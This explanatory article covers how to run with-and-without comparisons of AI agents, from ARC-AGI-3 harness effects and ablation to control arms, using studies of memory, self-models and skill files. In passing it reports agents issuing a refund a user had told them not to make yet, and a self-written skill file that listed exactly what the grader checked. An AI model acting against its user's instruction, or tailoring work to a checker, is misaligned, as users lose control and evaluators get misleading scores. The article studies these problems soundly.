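# How to Compare AI Agents With and Without One Added Cognitive Attribute

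## What a comparison with and without one attribute measures

An artificial agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses actions and pursues a task over several steps. Most current agents combine a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, with ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. Developers keep adding capabilities to these agents, such as a memory, a planning step, or a model of the agent's own state and abilities. An *attribute* is the capability whose effect an experimenter wants to measure. Experimenters usually build two versions of the agent, one with the attribute and one without, and give them the same tasks. The hard part is making the versions differ only in the attribute, because almost any addition to a program changes several things at once.

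### One model, two scores

A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported headline scores of 62.7% with a "Standard" harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness for GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI launched that month.

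A harness is the software that connects a model to its task. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness determines which tools the model can reach, what carries over from one request to the next and how much of the earlier interaction the model can see. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, the harness for these games also runs the chosen model on each game, requests a new answer when a structured one is invalid, records the run and produces a scorecard. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, replacing them with shorter versions.

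An earlier post, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), describes how the official harness, as it stood in July, affected another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs on Astra point the same way. The post doesn't report a score for either setting alone, so the gain can't be divided between the kept reasoning and compaction.

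The headline pair for Astra has a further wrinkle. The 62.7% comes from a run at "max" reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and the 99.9% from a run at "high". ARC Prize published all the levels, so the like-for-like differences take only a subtraction:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
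| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness made a large difference at every level, but no single number describes it. The scores on the right are close to the top of the scale, so the gap depends mostly on how low the model scores on the left.

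A difference in harness can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%, and many outlets set that figure beside Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had printed the pair itself, later pointed out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still enormous and comes from changing the model, while the increase from 62.7% to 98.6% comes from changing the harness.

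### The quantity sought

The *baseline* is the version of the agent without the attribute. An *arm* is one version of the agent run under one set of conditions, and an *attempt* is one run of one arm on one task, from its start to a recorded end. The comparison is meant to measure the difference between what the same agent achieves with the attribute and without it, other things equal.

It helps to write this down. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Let p₁(i) be the probability that the agent with the attribute passes task i, and p₀(i) the probability that the baseline does. Over N tasks the average effect is

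Δ = (1/N) × Σ [p₁(i) − p₀(i)].

The experimenter can't observe these probabilities directly and has to estimate Δ from passes and fails. Unlike with patients in a medical trial, the experimenter can copy an agent and reset the task so that both versions start from the same point.

"Other things equal" covers the model and its settings, the instructions, the tools, the starting state of each task, the resources an attempt may use and the scoring method. Any second difference between the arms that could also explain the result is a *confound*. Whether a difference counts as a confound depends on the claim. If the attribute is "the provider's context management" as a package, it includes both kept reasoning and compaction, but kept reasoning is a confound for a claim about compaction alone. The difference in effort between "max" and "high" is a confound for either claim, though the table shows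 that it has little effect compared with the change of harness.

Δ is also specific to the tasks used to measure it. The news site The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Anthropic's model Opus 4.6, inside a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one. An experimenter who had tried only the first game would have correctly reported a huge effect for that game, but the effect would not have predicted the result on the second.

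The choice of outcome matters too. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviews evidence on agents that write software and finds that gains at one layer of a system often fail to reach the final result. An improved memory may retrieve the right note more often without helping the agent finish more tasks. Δ describes the change in finished tasks.

### Adding a part and removing one

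An experimenter can create the two versions by adding the attribute to an agent that lacks it or by removing it from an agent that has it. Removal is called *ablation*, a term from biology, where it means removing or destroying tissue to learn what the tissue does. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) traces this method back more than two hundred years to early experiments on brains. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, with bringing the term into computing in 1975, by analogy with the biological studies.

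Newell was writing in a tutorial on speech-understanding systems, which combined several sources of knowledge, and it was hard to tell what each one contributed. As *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) recounts it, he argued that the contribution of each part is often unclear even in a system people have designed, so the practical course is to remove one part and see how performance changes. Researchers later did the same with the input features of language software and with portions of its training data. The term "ablation" has since broadened, and the instructions in *AblationBench* (2025), a test of how well AI systems plan such studies, note that an ablation can change a part as well as remove it.

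If adding an attribute and removing it produce the same pair of programs, the measured difference is the same either way. In practice they seldom do. Someone who adds a memory usually starts from an agent that works tolerably without one. Someone who removes a memory starts from an agent whose other parts rely on it, so the removal may break those parts too. A similar problem arises inside neural networks, where researchers often "remove" a component by setting its values to zero. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that this can introduce disruptions that never occur in the working network; a common alternative is to substitute the component's average value. Removal can also understate an attribute's effect when another part does the same job. If an agent has both a memory and a file of its own notes, removing the memory may change very little because the file makes up for it, while adding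 the memory to an agent with neither might help a great deal.

The dispute about ARC-AGI-3 is partly about whether the official harness removes something or the adapter adds something. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so it sees the official harness as removing something the model relies on, which lowers the score. ARC Prize treats the minimal interface as the baseline and the adapter as an addition. It wants to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it holds that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now reports both scores, labelled. But the gap of 35.9 points at max effort is poor evidence of how the same features would affect a model not trained to use them.

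### An invented example

Most published comparisons differ in several ways at once, so an invented example with fixed numbers makes it easier to see each problem separately. Suppose a developer gives a language-model agent a memory. The agent writes notes to a store as it works, and the software puts relevant notes back into the prompt, the text the model receives before each decision. The baseline is the same agent without the store. Each version attempts each of 200 tasks once. The agent with memory passes 118 and the baseline passes 102.

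The agent passed 59% of the tasks with memory and 51% without it, a difference of 16 tasks or 8 percentage points. Memory may have caused this difference, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

The agent with memory probably used more tokens than the baseline, because it also wrote notes and read them back. Perhaps any extra computation, such as a second look at each answer, would have produced the same passes, but this has not been tested. Extra computation cannot explain the ARC-AGI-3 gap, because the higher-scoring adapter runs used fewer tokens. ARC Prize found that they used 49% fewer in total on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved.

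Notes also lengthen the prompt, whatever they contain. Their presence alone may improve performance by repeating the goal or nudging the model towards a more careful style. But OpenAI remarks that a fuller context can slightly impair performance, in which case the 8 points would understate how much the content of the notes helps.

A more mundane and quite likely explanation is that the memory arm's tasks were easier. This would happen if it ran second and the first arm had left files behind or installed missing software. Jarmak makes the general point that a higher score can come from an easier test as well as from a better system.

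The difference may also be due to chance. With one attempt per task, some of the 118 passes would turn into fails on a second try, and so would some of the 102. In ARC Prize's table, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with low reasoning under the Standard harness, the reverse of what one would expect. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run rather than average several, so we can't tell from the table whether chance produced that reversal. Chance is unlikely to explain the main result, since Astra scored more than 35 points higher with the adapter at all six reasoning levels. It is harder to rule out in small experiments. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports a trial in which Astra, controlling robot arms, stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in 10 of 10 with a modified version. This suggests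 that the modification helped, but three more successes with the original software would have narrowed the gap to 8 against 10.

### Three kinds of stopping

People who run these experiments use "stop" for three different decisions. The experimenter should write down a separate rule for each before the first attempt.

An agent's attempt at a task ends when the agent finishes, gives up, or reaches a limit on actions, tokens, time or money. ARC Prize's starter program for ARC-AGI-3 has a setting called MAX_ACTIONS, which limits the number of actions the agent may take in each game. ARC Prize gives 50 as an example and calls MAX_ACTIONS the best single setting to adjust. Because this setting can readily change the score, it has to be the same in both arms. The comparison also needs a rule for scoring an attempt that reaches a limit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts the remaining tasks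 as incorrect where a model failed to produce full output.

The decision about when to end data collection covers the whole experiment. It sets how many tasks to run, and how many attempts to make at each, before anyone compares the totals. In the memory example, the plan was 200 tasks and one attempt per arm. If the developer had instead watched the running score and stopped when the memory arm was comfortably ahead, the final lead would partly reflect when they stopped. A spending limit can also end data collection, if people enforce it. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but the twelve Astra runs in its table cost between $17,332 and $49,791.

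A *halting condition* is an event, written down beforehand, that stops the experiment for safety regardless of the results so far, such as an agent reaching a system outside its test environment. In one advanced set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and reported no evidence that the model tried to break out. If it had tried, the right response would have been to stop both arms and investigate. The interrupted attempt should then be recorded as halted. Recording it as an ordinary fail would lower that arm's score for a reason unrelated to skill at the task, and deleting it would hide the experiment's most important finding.

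## Defining the attribute and adding nothing else

In the invented example, "memory" meant a store of notes and the software that puts relevant notes back into the prompt. Another developer might use the word for a longer conversation history, or for retraining the model on past tasks, and would be measuring a different Δ. "Self-model" is even less specific. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes several systems that researchers have built under that name. Some robots learn to predict the shape or movements of their own bodies, and use the predictions to plan or to recover from damage. Some neural networks learn to predict their own internal states. The paper proposes a network that learns to predict how its functioning will change when part of its structure changes. A benefit found in one of these would be weak evidence about the others.

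### From a word to a specification

An *operational definition* replaces the attribute's name with a description of something an experimenter can build and check. For a part of an agent, the definition has to state what the part reads, what it writes, what uses its output, and what observation would show that the part is absent.

Two published examples show how much definitions of a self-model can differ. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify images or text and also to predict their own activations, the numbers their internal units produce. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built small agents in which a separate part compresses the agent's internal state into a summary and another turns that summary into a statement of confidence.

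| Part | Reads | Writes | What uses the output | What would show it absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (invented example) | the agent's observations and replies | notes to a store | the model, through its prompt | an empty store and no notes in any prompt |
| Self-model, Premakumar and colleagues | the values entering the network's last layer | predicted activations | the training procedure only | no prediction outputs, and no penalty in training for poor self-prediction |
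| Self-model, Phua | a shared workspace, the agent's running state, its action preferences and two measures of uncertainty | a summary of 64 numbers | the confidence output and, in one set-up, the choice of action | zeros in place of the summary |

The classifying networks use the predicted activations only during training, so deleting the predictions afterwards can't change any classification. In Phua's agents, by contrast, deleting the summary immediately changes the confidence output. If an experimenter writes only "we added a self-model", readers can't tell which of these results to expect.

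The entry on absence needs to describe something a person can check in a log or a network's internal values. "The agent no longer seems to know itself" is inadequate because it would also describe an agent with a poorly trained self-model.

### What else changes with it

Adding a part usually adds parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, so controlling for size starts with counting them in both arms. Premakumar and colleagues removed the self-prediction outputs before measuring each network's complexity, so the networks they compared had the same structure and differed only in the values of their weights. If the part has to stay, researchers can use a sham arm of the same size to measure the effect of size alone.

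The training signal is easier to overlook. Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, and these networks had a loss with two terms:

L = w_c × L_c + w_s × L_s.

L_c penalises wrong classifications, and L_s is the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual activations. The weights w_c and w_s set how much each task counts. Training can reduce L_s by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict, since both depend on the same network. Premakumar and colleagues found signs of the second. With self-modelling, the weights in the last layer were less spread out, and an estimate of how many parameters the network effectively used was generally lower. Accuracy did not improve. In the smallest networks, with the heaviest emphasis on self-prediction, learning of the main task broke down. To catch such changes, an experimenter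 has to list every term in the loss and every set of training data for both arms, including those that look like technical details.

Adding an attribute to a language-model agent also changes its prompt. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) gave agents tasks that depended on a fact from an earlier session, such as an agreed refund. All arms had the same instructions, tools and settings and differed only in the block of text that held the memories. Mishra and Mishra also counted every token the memory used. On the easiest customer-support tasks, an agent without memory cost $0.00046 per session, and an agent that reread the full transcripts cost $0.00126. Both amounts are small, but the 2.7-fold difference matters if the question is what the content of the memories contributed.

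Access to information needs the closest checking when the attribute itself carries information. A memory is supposed to supply facts from earlier sessions, so it is a leak if the agent can find those facts anywhere else. Before each test session, Mishra and Mishra's software checked that the needed fact was absent from both the session's inputs and the starting state of the simulated world. Agents without memory passed none of the tasks that depended on an earlier fact, in any of nine combinations of subject and difficulty. They passed 83% to 100% of the tasks that needed no earlier fact, so the baseline worked.

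Early trials still had a second leak. Some agents issued the refund in the session where the user first mentioned it, although the user had told them not to act yet. The later test session then began with the refund already made, so the agent passed without remembering anything. The fix was to count a pass only if the required condition changed from false to true during the test session. In a run of 9,940 sessions, this rule caught 22 cases.

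Unrelated edits to the software can also make the arms differ. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, studied a simulated mining settlement in which a tribunal decides who or what caused a collapse. They tested a rule that makes each warning keep a record of the reading it replaced, which lets the tribunal recognise a sudden alarm and examine the site closely. The arms with and without the rule differed by one commit, a single recorded change to the code. The tribunal blamed the wrong cause in 44 of 107 sabotage cases without the rule and in 4 with it. A third arm, running the newest version of the program, also gave 4, so the later edits had made no difference. For several other experiments, the team built switches and required the program to reproduce the original behaviour exactly, at a fixed random seed, when the switches were at their null settings. They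 also found that matching the source code was not enough, because two versions with the same source could behave differently once compiled.

### Checking that the attribute is present, and in use

A *manipulation check* tests whether the attribute is present and in use in one arm and absent in the other. It is separate from the main outcome because a difference in pass rates can't by itself prove that the experimenter changed the intended attribute.

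A language model's no-thinking mode can fail the check as an "off" arm because it may leave some reasoning in place. Some models have a thinking mode, in which the model writes out long working before it answers, and a no-thinking mode, in which the software inserts an empty thinking section meant to make the model go straight to the answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) compared the two modes in Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy was 63% with thinking and 24% without. Responses averaged 11,394 tokens with thinking and 4,062 without, which is still far longer than a bare answer. The paper concludes that the switch only partly suppresses reasoning, so the 39-point gap is between more reasoning and less.

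Further training with thinking switched off can increase the amount of reasoning a model writes in its responses. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained the same model in this mode, rewarding correct final answers. Accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. This gain doesn't show that the model learned to do mathematics without thinking, because the average response also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13.0 per response. Such text measures are easy to compute, and *Thinking Leakage* (2026), a separate study of the same problem, describes earlier work by Gan and colleagues that used token counts and the density of reasoning phrases in this way.

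Zhu and colleagues also looked inside the model. Let v be the average difference between the model's activations in thinking and no-thinking mode on the same text, and let δ be the shift in its no-thinking activations after training. They computed

α = ⟨δ, v⟩ / ‖v‖²,

which is 0 if training caused no movement in the direction of thinking mode and 1 if it covered the whole distance. For the 8B model α reached 0.56. There was also a shift of about the same size at right angles to v, so thinking mode wasn't the only thing the activations moved towards. A more direct test came from an exchange of parts. When the team took the eight dimensions of activation that best separated the modes and put back their values from the untrained model, 75% of the improvement disappeared.

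An "on" arm can fail too, because an agent may have an attribute without using it. In one of Mishra and Mishra's arms, the software searched past sessions for relevant passages and added them to the prompt. On tasks where the user had revised a fact, the latest value reached the prompt in 55 test sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The search tended to return old and new values together without marking which was newer. The software that traced whether the agent used a value agreed with a human reader in 93 of 100 sampled cases, and all its errors were missed uses, so the true number may be a little above 30.

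Even when an agent reads a memory before acting, the memory's content may not have affected what it did. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the contents of agents' memories as well as removing them. They emptied some records, shuffled the steps in others, substituted material from unrelated tasks, or filled the space with meaningless symbols. In one system, ReasoningBank, the memory holds only condensed lessons from past attempts. Removing these lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but corrupting them or replacing them with symbols made little difference and occasionally raised success slightly. Testing the agent only with and without the lessons would have suggested that their content caused the gain, which seems instead to have come from some feature of having a block of text there. In two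 other systems, which also supplied full records of earlier successes, replacing those records with irrelevant ones harmed performance about as much as deleting them.

For the invented memory, these results suggest three checks before attributing the 8 points to the notes. The developer can search the baseline's logs for stray notes and count how often a relevant note reached the prompt in the arm with memory. The developer can also edit a note on a few extra tasks, for example by changing a delivery address, and see whether the parcel goes to the new address. Dropping the attempts in which the agent ignored its notes would be a mistake, because the remaining attempts might be the easier tasks and the baseline has no matching set to compare them with.

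### Trained with it, or switched on

An agent may owe something to an attribute that is no longer running. Let Y(t, s) be an agent's score, where t is 1 if the agent trained with the attribute and 0 if it didn't, and s is 1 if the attribute is on during the test. The whole difference between an agent that has always had the attribute and one that never had it splits into two:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] + [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)].

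The first bracket is the effect of switching the attribute on in an agent that trained with it. The second is the effect of that training when the attribute is switched off. Premakumar and colleagues measured only the second, because they removed the self-prediction outputs before taking measurements. If a developer adds a store of notes to a model without retraining it, the second bracket is zero.

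The second bracket can also be negative. An agent that has learned to rely on a part may do worse without it than an agent that never had it, in which case switching the part off overstates its contribution. OpenAI made this kind of complaint about the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness. Published results can therefore differ depending on whether researchers switched the part off or trained two agents separately, even when both results are correct.

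### Phua's self-model

Phua's experiments, posted in December 2025, are an unusually good example of all this because he describes the wiring and the training in detail. He built a series of increasingly complex agents for small grid worlds. A0 reacts only to what it currently sees. A1 adds a recurrent network of 64 units, which carries information from one step to the next. B1 adds a workspace of four slots whose contents go to the part that chooses actions, and B2 adds the self-model.

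The added attributes come from theories of consciousness. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among its specialised processes. Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state.

All the agents learned by behaviour cloning, which means copying the actions of a program that knows the right answers. Phua chose this over trial-and-error learning so that the effects of a failure to explore, or of an unstable training run, wouldn't be mistaken for the effects of a difference in architecture. For the main comparisons, he trained agents from 20 random seeds per condition and counted each trained agent as one observation.

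In the first experiment, a B2 agent sees a degraded cue and walks to one of two zones to report which cue it was. On half the trials, it then states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. A number above 0.5 counts as a bet, which scores +1 if the agent was right and −1 if it was wrong, and a lower number counts as declining to bet.

Accuracy measures how well the agent does the task. *Type-2 AUROC* measures whether the agent's confidence tracks its correctness (the letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). Take one correct and one incorrect trial at random, with confidences c⁺ and c⁻. Then

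AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻).

A value of 1 means that confidence is always higher on correct trials, and 0.5 means that it carries no information about correctness.

Phua tested each trained agent twice, once intact and once with the self-model's summary set to zero. Accuracy was 88.5% with the self-model and 88.2% without it. The average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.50, and it was 0.50 for every seed. Phua compares this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can tell apart objects they say they can't see.

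The result follows from how the agent's parts were connected. In this experiment, the part that chooses actions read the workspace directly, so zeroing the summary did not change its inputs. The confidence output read only the summary, so with the summary zeroed it produced nearly the same confidence every time, about 0.54. When all confidences are equal, the first term in the formula is 0 and the second is ½, so the formula gives 0.50. Any agent with these connections would show the same collapse, whatever its self-model had learned.

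Phua ran three sets of controls. First, he replaced the summary with noise or with shuffled values. The AUROC again fell to about 0.50, so a signal without the right content isn't enough. Second, he compared the self-model with principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data by keeping the directions of greatest variation. The self-model predicted correctness better, by 5.1% in AUROC. Third, he switched off the workspace but left the self-model on. The AUROC was 0.49, as expected if the self-model had lost its source of information.

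The controls show that the summary contains information about the agent's errors, but not that an agent needs a self-model to have it. Phua trained the confidence output on examples labelled by whether the agent's intended answer was right, and no arm sent that output to the workspace by another route with the same training. The small advantage over principal component analysis suggests that a simpler route might do nearly as well.

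### The workspace and the noise test

In the second experiment the agent sees two cues, crosses an empty room, and reports first one cue and then the other. B1 reported both correctly in 99.5% of episodes. When Phua cut the workspace from four slots to two, the figure dropped to 28.1%, and with no slots it was 0%. B1's accuracy per step was 90.7%, compared with 16.1% for A0 and 15.2% for A1. Guessing among seven possible actions gives 14.3%.

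We can learn almost nothing about workspaces from the comparison with A0 and A1. As Phua acknowledges, he routed the cues only through the workspace, which neither agent had, so both were guessing about cues they had never seen. A small follow-up with five seeds gives an idea of how much this mattered. When an A1 agent with a self-model but no workspace received the cues directly, its accuracy before any noise was 79.9%.

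The comparison among four, two and no slots is better, since it keeps the agent the same. The zero is again a matter of wiring. The 28.1% is more informative, but Phua removed the slots after training, and an agent that had trained with two slots from the start might have managed two cues perfectly well. (The paper gives two standardised effect sizes for the drop from four slots to two, 9.70 in the results and 1.65 in the discussion. The reported test statistic, t = 31.3 with 20 agents on each side, fits the first.)

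In the third experiment, Phua added random noise to the workspace and recorded the level at which accuracy on the reports fell to 75%. On a scale where 1 equals the normal variation of the signal, B1 reached that point at about 0.04, while B2 was still above 80% at 0.50, the highest level tested. B2 was just as robust over the range tested with the self-model off and its actions reading straight from the workspace, so the result is not evidence that the self-model filters out noise.

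In the notation above, the first bracket showed no effect that this test could detect, and the advantage over B1 lies in the second. B2's training included the extra loss for judging its own correctness, and B1's didn't. That loss may have reshaped the parts the two agents share, much as self-prediction reshaped the networks of Premakumar and colleagues, though nobody has shown this for B2. In another five-seed follow-up, Phua replaced the self-model with an ordinary compressing layer of the same width, and the agent was fragile, with a threshold of 0.023. But he trained that layer by behaviour cloning alone, so the comparison changes both the part and the loss. An agent with B1's parts and B2's loss would help to separate them. The same follow-up also weakens the headline figure, since two of its five B2 agents did fall to 75%, at an average noise level of 0.167.

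### Why a functional effect doesn't settle consciousness

Phua says his agents are not conscious. He calls them reference implementations of the theories and limits his claims to *access consciousness*, the availability of information for report and action, as opposed to subjective experience.

That restraint is right, and would be even if the agents were larger. Someone who accepts higher-order theories and someone who rejects them would both predict an AUROC of 0.50 after seeing the wiring diagram, so observing 0.50 can't favour either view. This kind of experiment can show whether a mechanism performs a certain function. Concluding anything about experience requires the further premise that performing the function is enough for experience. Proponents and critics of the theories dispute that premise, and the grid-world measurements would be the same whichever side was right.

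The experimenter also can't simply borrow a measure that works on people. In human brains, a magnetic pulse sets off a more complex response during wakefulness than during deep sleep or anaesthesia. Phua tried an analogue, injecting a burst of noise and measuring how hard the agent's subsequent states were to compress. B1 scored 0.33, A1 scored 0.78, and the purely reactive A0 scored 0.84. If the scores were interpreted as they would be for a human brain, the agent with no memory would rank highest. Phua's explanation is that a shared workspace makes activity more orderly, while a floundering agent can produce complicated traces for no good reason.

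### Testing whether a workspace is used

Switching off Phua's workspace showed that the task depended on it, but didn't show how the agent used its contents. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) investigates this with a small language model whose modules can exchange information only through a workspace. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?" the model needs both facts. The first module might send the holder's name for the second to look up, which the paper calls recombination. Or, if the first module has access to both facts, it might work out the answer and send that for the second to pass on, which the paper calls relay. Accuracy is high in both cases, and in both it drops sharply when the channel is cut.

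Their test runs the model on one input but replaces the first module's message with the one it produced for another input. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module doesn't use the message, the answer should be "room". If it relays an answer from the message, the answer should be "kitchen". If it takes Bill's name from the message and looks up his location in its own memory, the answer should be "hospital". He and Wu first tried this on networks built to relay or to recombine, and the test identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases.

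In the four main models, the swap produced the answer that recombination predicts in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap. Two other models with the same architecture but different training data both answered nearly every question and failed without the workspace, yet one relayed in 511 of 512 cases and the other recombined in all 512. In a third design, where one module could read every record, the workspace was barely used, and replacing its entire contents changed none of 2,048 answers.

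Ablation can also fail to show that a model uses its workspace. He and Wu gave two models a second route between the modules and trained them to cope without the workspace. Switching the workspace off then reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. Swapping the message still changed 76 and 134 answers to the one that recombination predicts, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. In the main models, by contrast, ablation made the workspace look more important than the missing information could explain. With the workspace off, the best possible guesser using only the second module's memory would answer 46% to 53% of the two-fact questions correctly, but the models answered only 21% to 27% correctly. The rest of the loss is the negative second bracket, which is the disruption caused by removing something the agent had learned to expect.

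The main models have 6.9 million parameters and cover four objects, four people and four places, so the near-perfect results may not generalize. In one pretrained model with about 1.5 billion parameters, a similar swap raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The experimenter also has to know which message to swap and what each account predicts, which is feasible for a note in an agent's memory but much harder for a vague attribute such as "self-awareness".

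### When the parts won't come apart

Sometimes an attribute consists of several mechanisms that the experimenter can't remove one at a time. Marsden and colleagues simulated a settlement whose inhabitants have a gate that determines which observations become lasting beliefs. Removing the gate raised the average number of stored beliefs from 817 to 44,021 and cut the number of actions the settlement accepted from 16.7 to 5.7 per run. The effect is large, but it comes from three runs per arm in one invented world.

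However, the gate also controlled novelty, limited intake and provided the route by which observations became beliefs, so removing it removed all three functions at once. The paper therefore attributes the collapse to their combined loss, with "no sub-mechanism attribution inside the entangled collapse". The experiment supports this claim, but not the broader one that limiting intake makes agents effective.

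The invented memory is the same kind of bundle, because adding the store also adds an instruction to write notes, extra output and a longer prompt. Until the developer runs further arms that separate these four changes, they can credit a gain only to the bundle as a whole.

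## Choosing the baseline and the control arms

Adding a memory changes an agent in several ways at once. An experimenter separates the effects of these changes by adding *control arms*, which are versions of the agent that have some of the changes but not others. For example, if an agent given irrelevant notes improves as much as one given real notes, the content of the notes probably didn't cause the gain.

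### What each arm rules out

The plain baseline shows how many tasks the agent would pass without the added attribute, provided that it has a fair chance at them. Phua's simplest agents did not have a fair chance, because they never received the cues they were supposed to report.

A sham arm replaces the attribute with a part that has the same size and uses the same compute but lacks the attribute's working content. An equal-size arm instead adds the same capacity to the agent's ordinary parts, for example by widening the layers of a neural network. A simple-alternative arm uses the simplest mechanism that might do the same job as the attribute. A tuned baseline is the original agent after its developer has put as much work into improving it as into the new one.

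| Rival explanation | Arm that tests it | For the invented memory |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would have passed these tasks anyway | plain baseline | no store |
| Any text in that position would have helped | sham arm | notes of the same length about unrelated work |
| A bigger agent does better | equal-size arm | a larger model without a store, if the memory adds trained parameters |
| Something simpler would do | cheapest alternative | the last transcript pasted into the prompt, or repeated attempts at equal cost |
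| The new version had more attention from its developer | tuned baseline | the old prompt after the same number of revisions |
| The test couldn't have detected a gain (when there is none) | positive control | notes that a person has written and checked |

Few experiments need all six arms. A claim that the content of the notes matters requires the sham arm, but someone deciding whether to pay for a memory system should care more about the cheapest alternative.

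### SkillsBench

Research on skill files shows how much you can learn from a plain baseline. A skill file contains written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and examples, and the model can load it when it looks relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without these files on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Every attempt started in a fresh copy of the environment, and a fixed program checked the result.

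They paired models with harnesses in 18 combinations and ran each combination three times on each of 87 tasks, both with and without skills, for a total of 9,396 runs. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with skills that people had selected for the task, a gain of 16.6 points. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. One task was to analyze hedge funds' regulatory filings. No agent passed it without the skill file, which explained where to find the filings and how to compare them across quarters. With the file, agents passed 68.5% of the time. But skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases because the file called for a more elaborate method than the task required.

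The 16.6-point average depends on how Li and colleagues chose the tasks and skills. Reviewers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the two conditions, contributors had to confirm that their task was much easier with skills, and the skill files came from the top quarter of a quality ranking. These choices are sensible for a benchmark that compares skills, but they make the average a poor forecast for someone who installs a library of skills. Another benchmark, SWE-Skills-Bench, found only limited gains and some losses in software repositories, according to *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026). SkillsBench has also replaced some tasks and edited others, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026).

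Even on the chosen tasks, comparing the two arms can't separate the effect of useful instructions from the effect of a longer prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call for length-matched controls. They did run a third arm, in which one session of the agent wrote its own skill files and a fresh session used them. In the three combinations they tested, this arm's pass rate was 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points below the no-skills baseline.

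The arm with self-written files has too many other problems to serve as a sham. In 10 of 12 inspected runs from two of the combinations, the agent never opened the files. Unread files shouldn't lower a fresh session's score by 11 points, so either those runs were unusual or something else differed from the baseline. The third combination also used a higher effort setting than its baseline. In the clearest success for a self-written skill, the agent had written the skill inside the test environment, and the file listed the exact items that the checking program would test for.

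### Sham skill files

Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, ran the missing sham arm for skills that a language model had written. The experiment used 56 data-science tasks and nine model configurations. The sham was a guide to setting up office supplies, with the same layout as the real skill and within 1% of its length. Pass rates were 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the real skill and 66.9% with the sham. The whole effect splits into two parts:

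real − none = (real − sham) + (sham − none) = 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8 points.

The data-science content added an estimated 0.6 points (95% interval −2.2 to 3.4), and a long, irrelevant file subtracted an estimated 1.4 points. Neither effect is distinguishable from zero.

This doesn't contradict SkillsBench, where people had selected the skills. Huang's skills came from one unedited session per type of task, and the models already passed two thirds of the tasks without them. The experiment also had no arm with expert-written skills as a positive control, so we can't tell whether these tasks would have revealed the benefit of a good skill.

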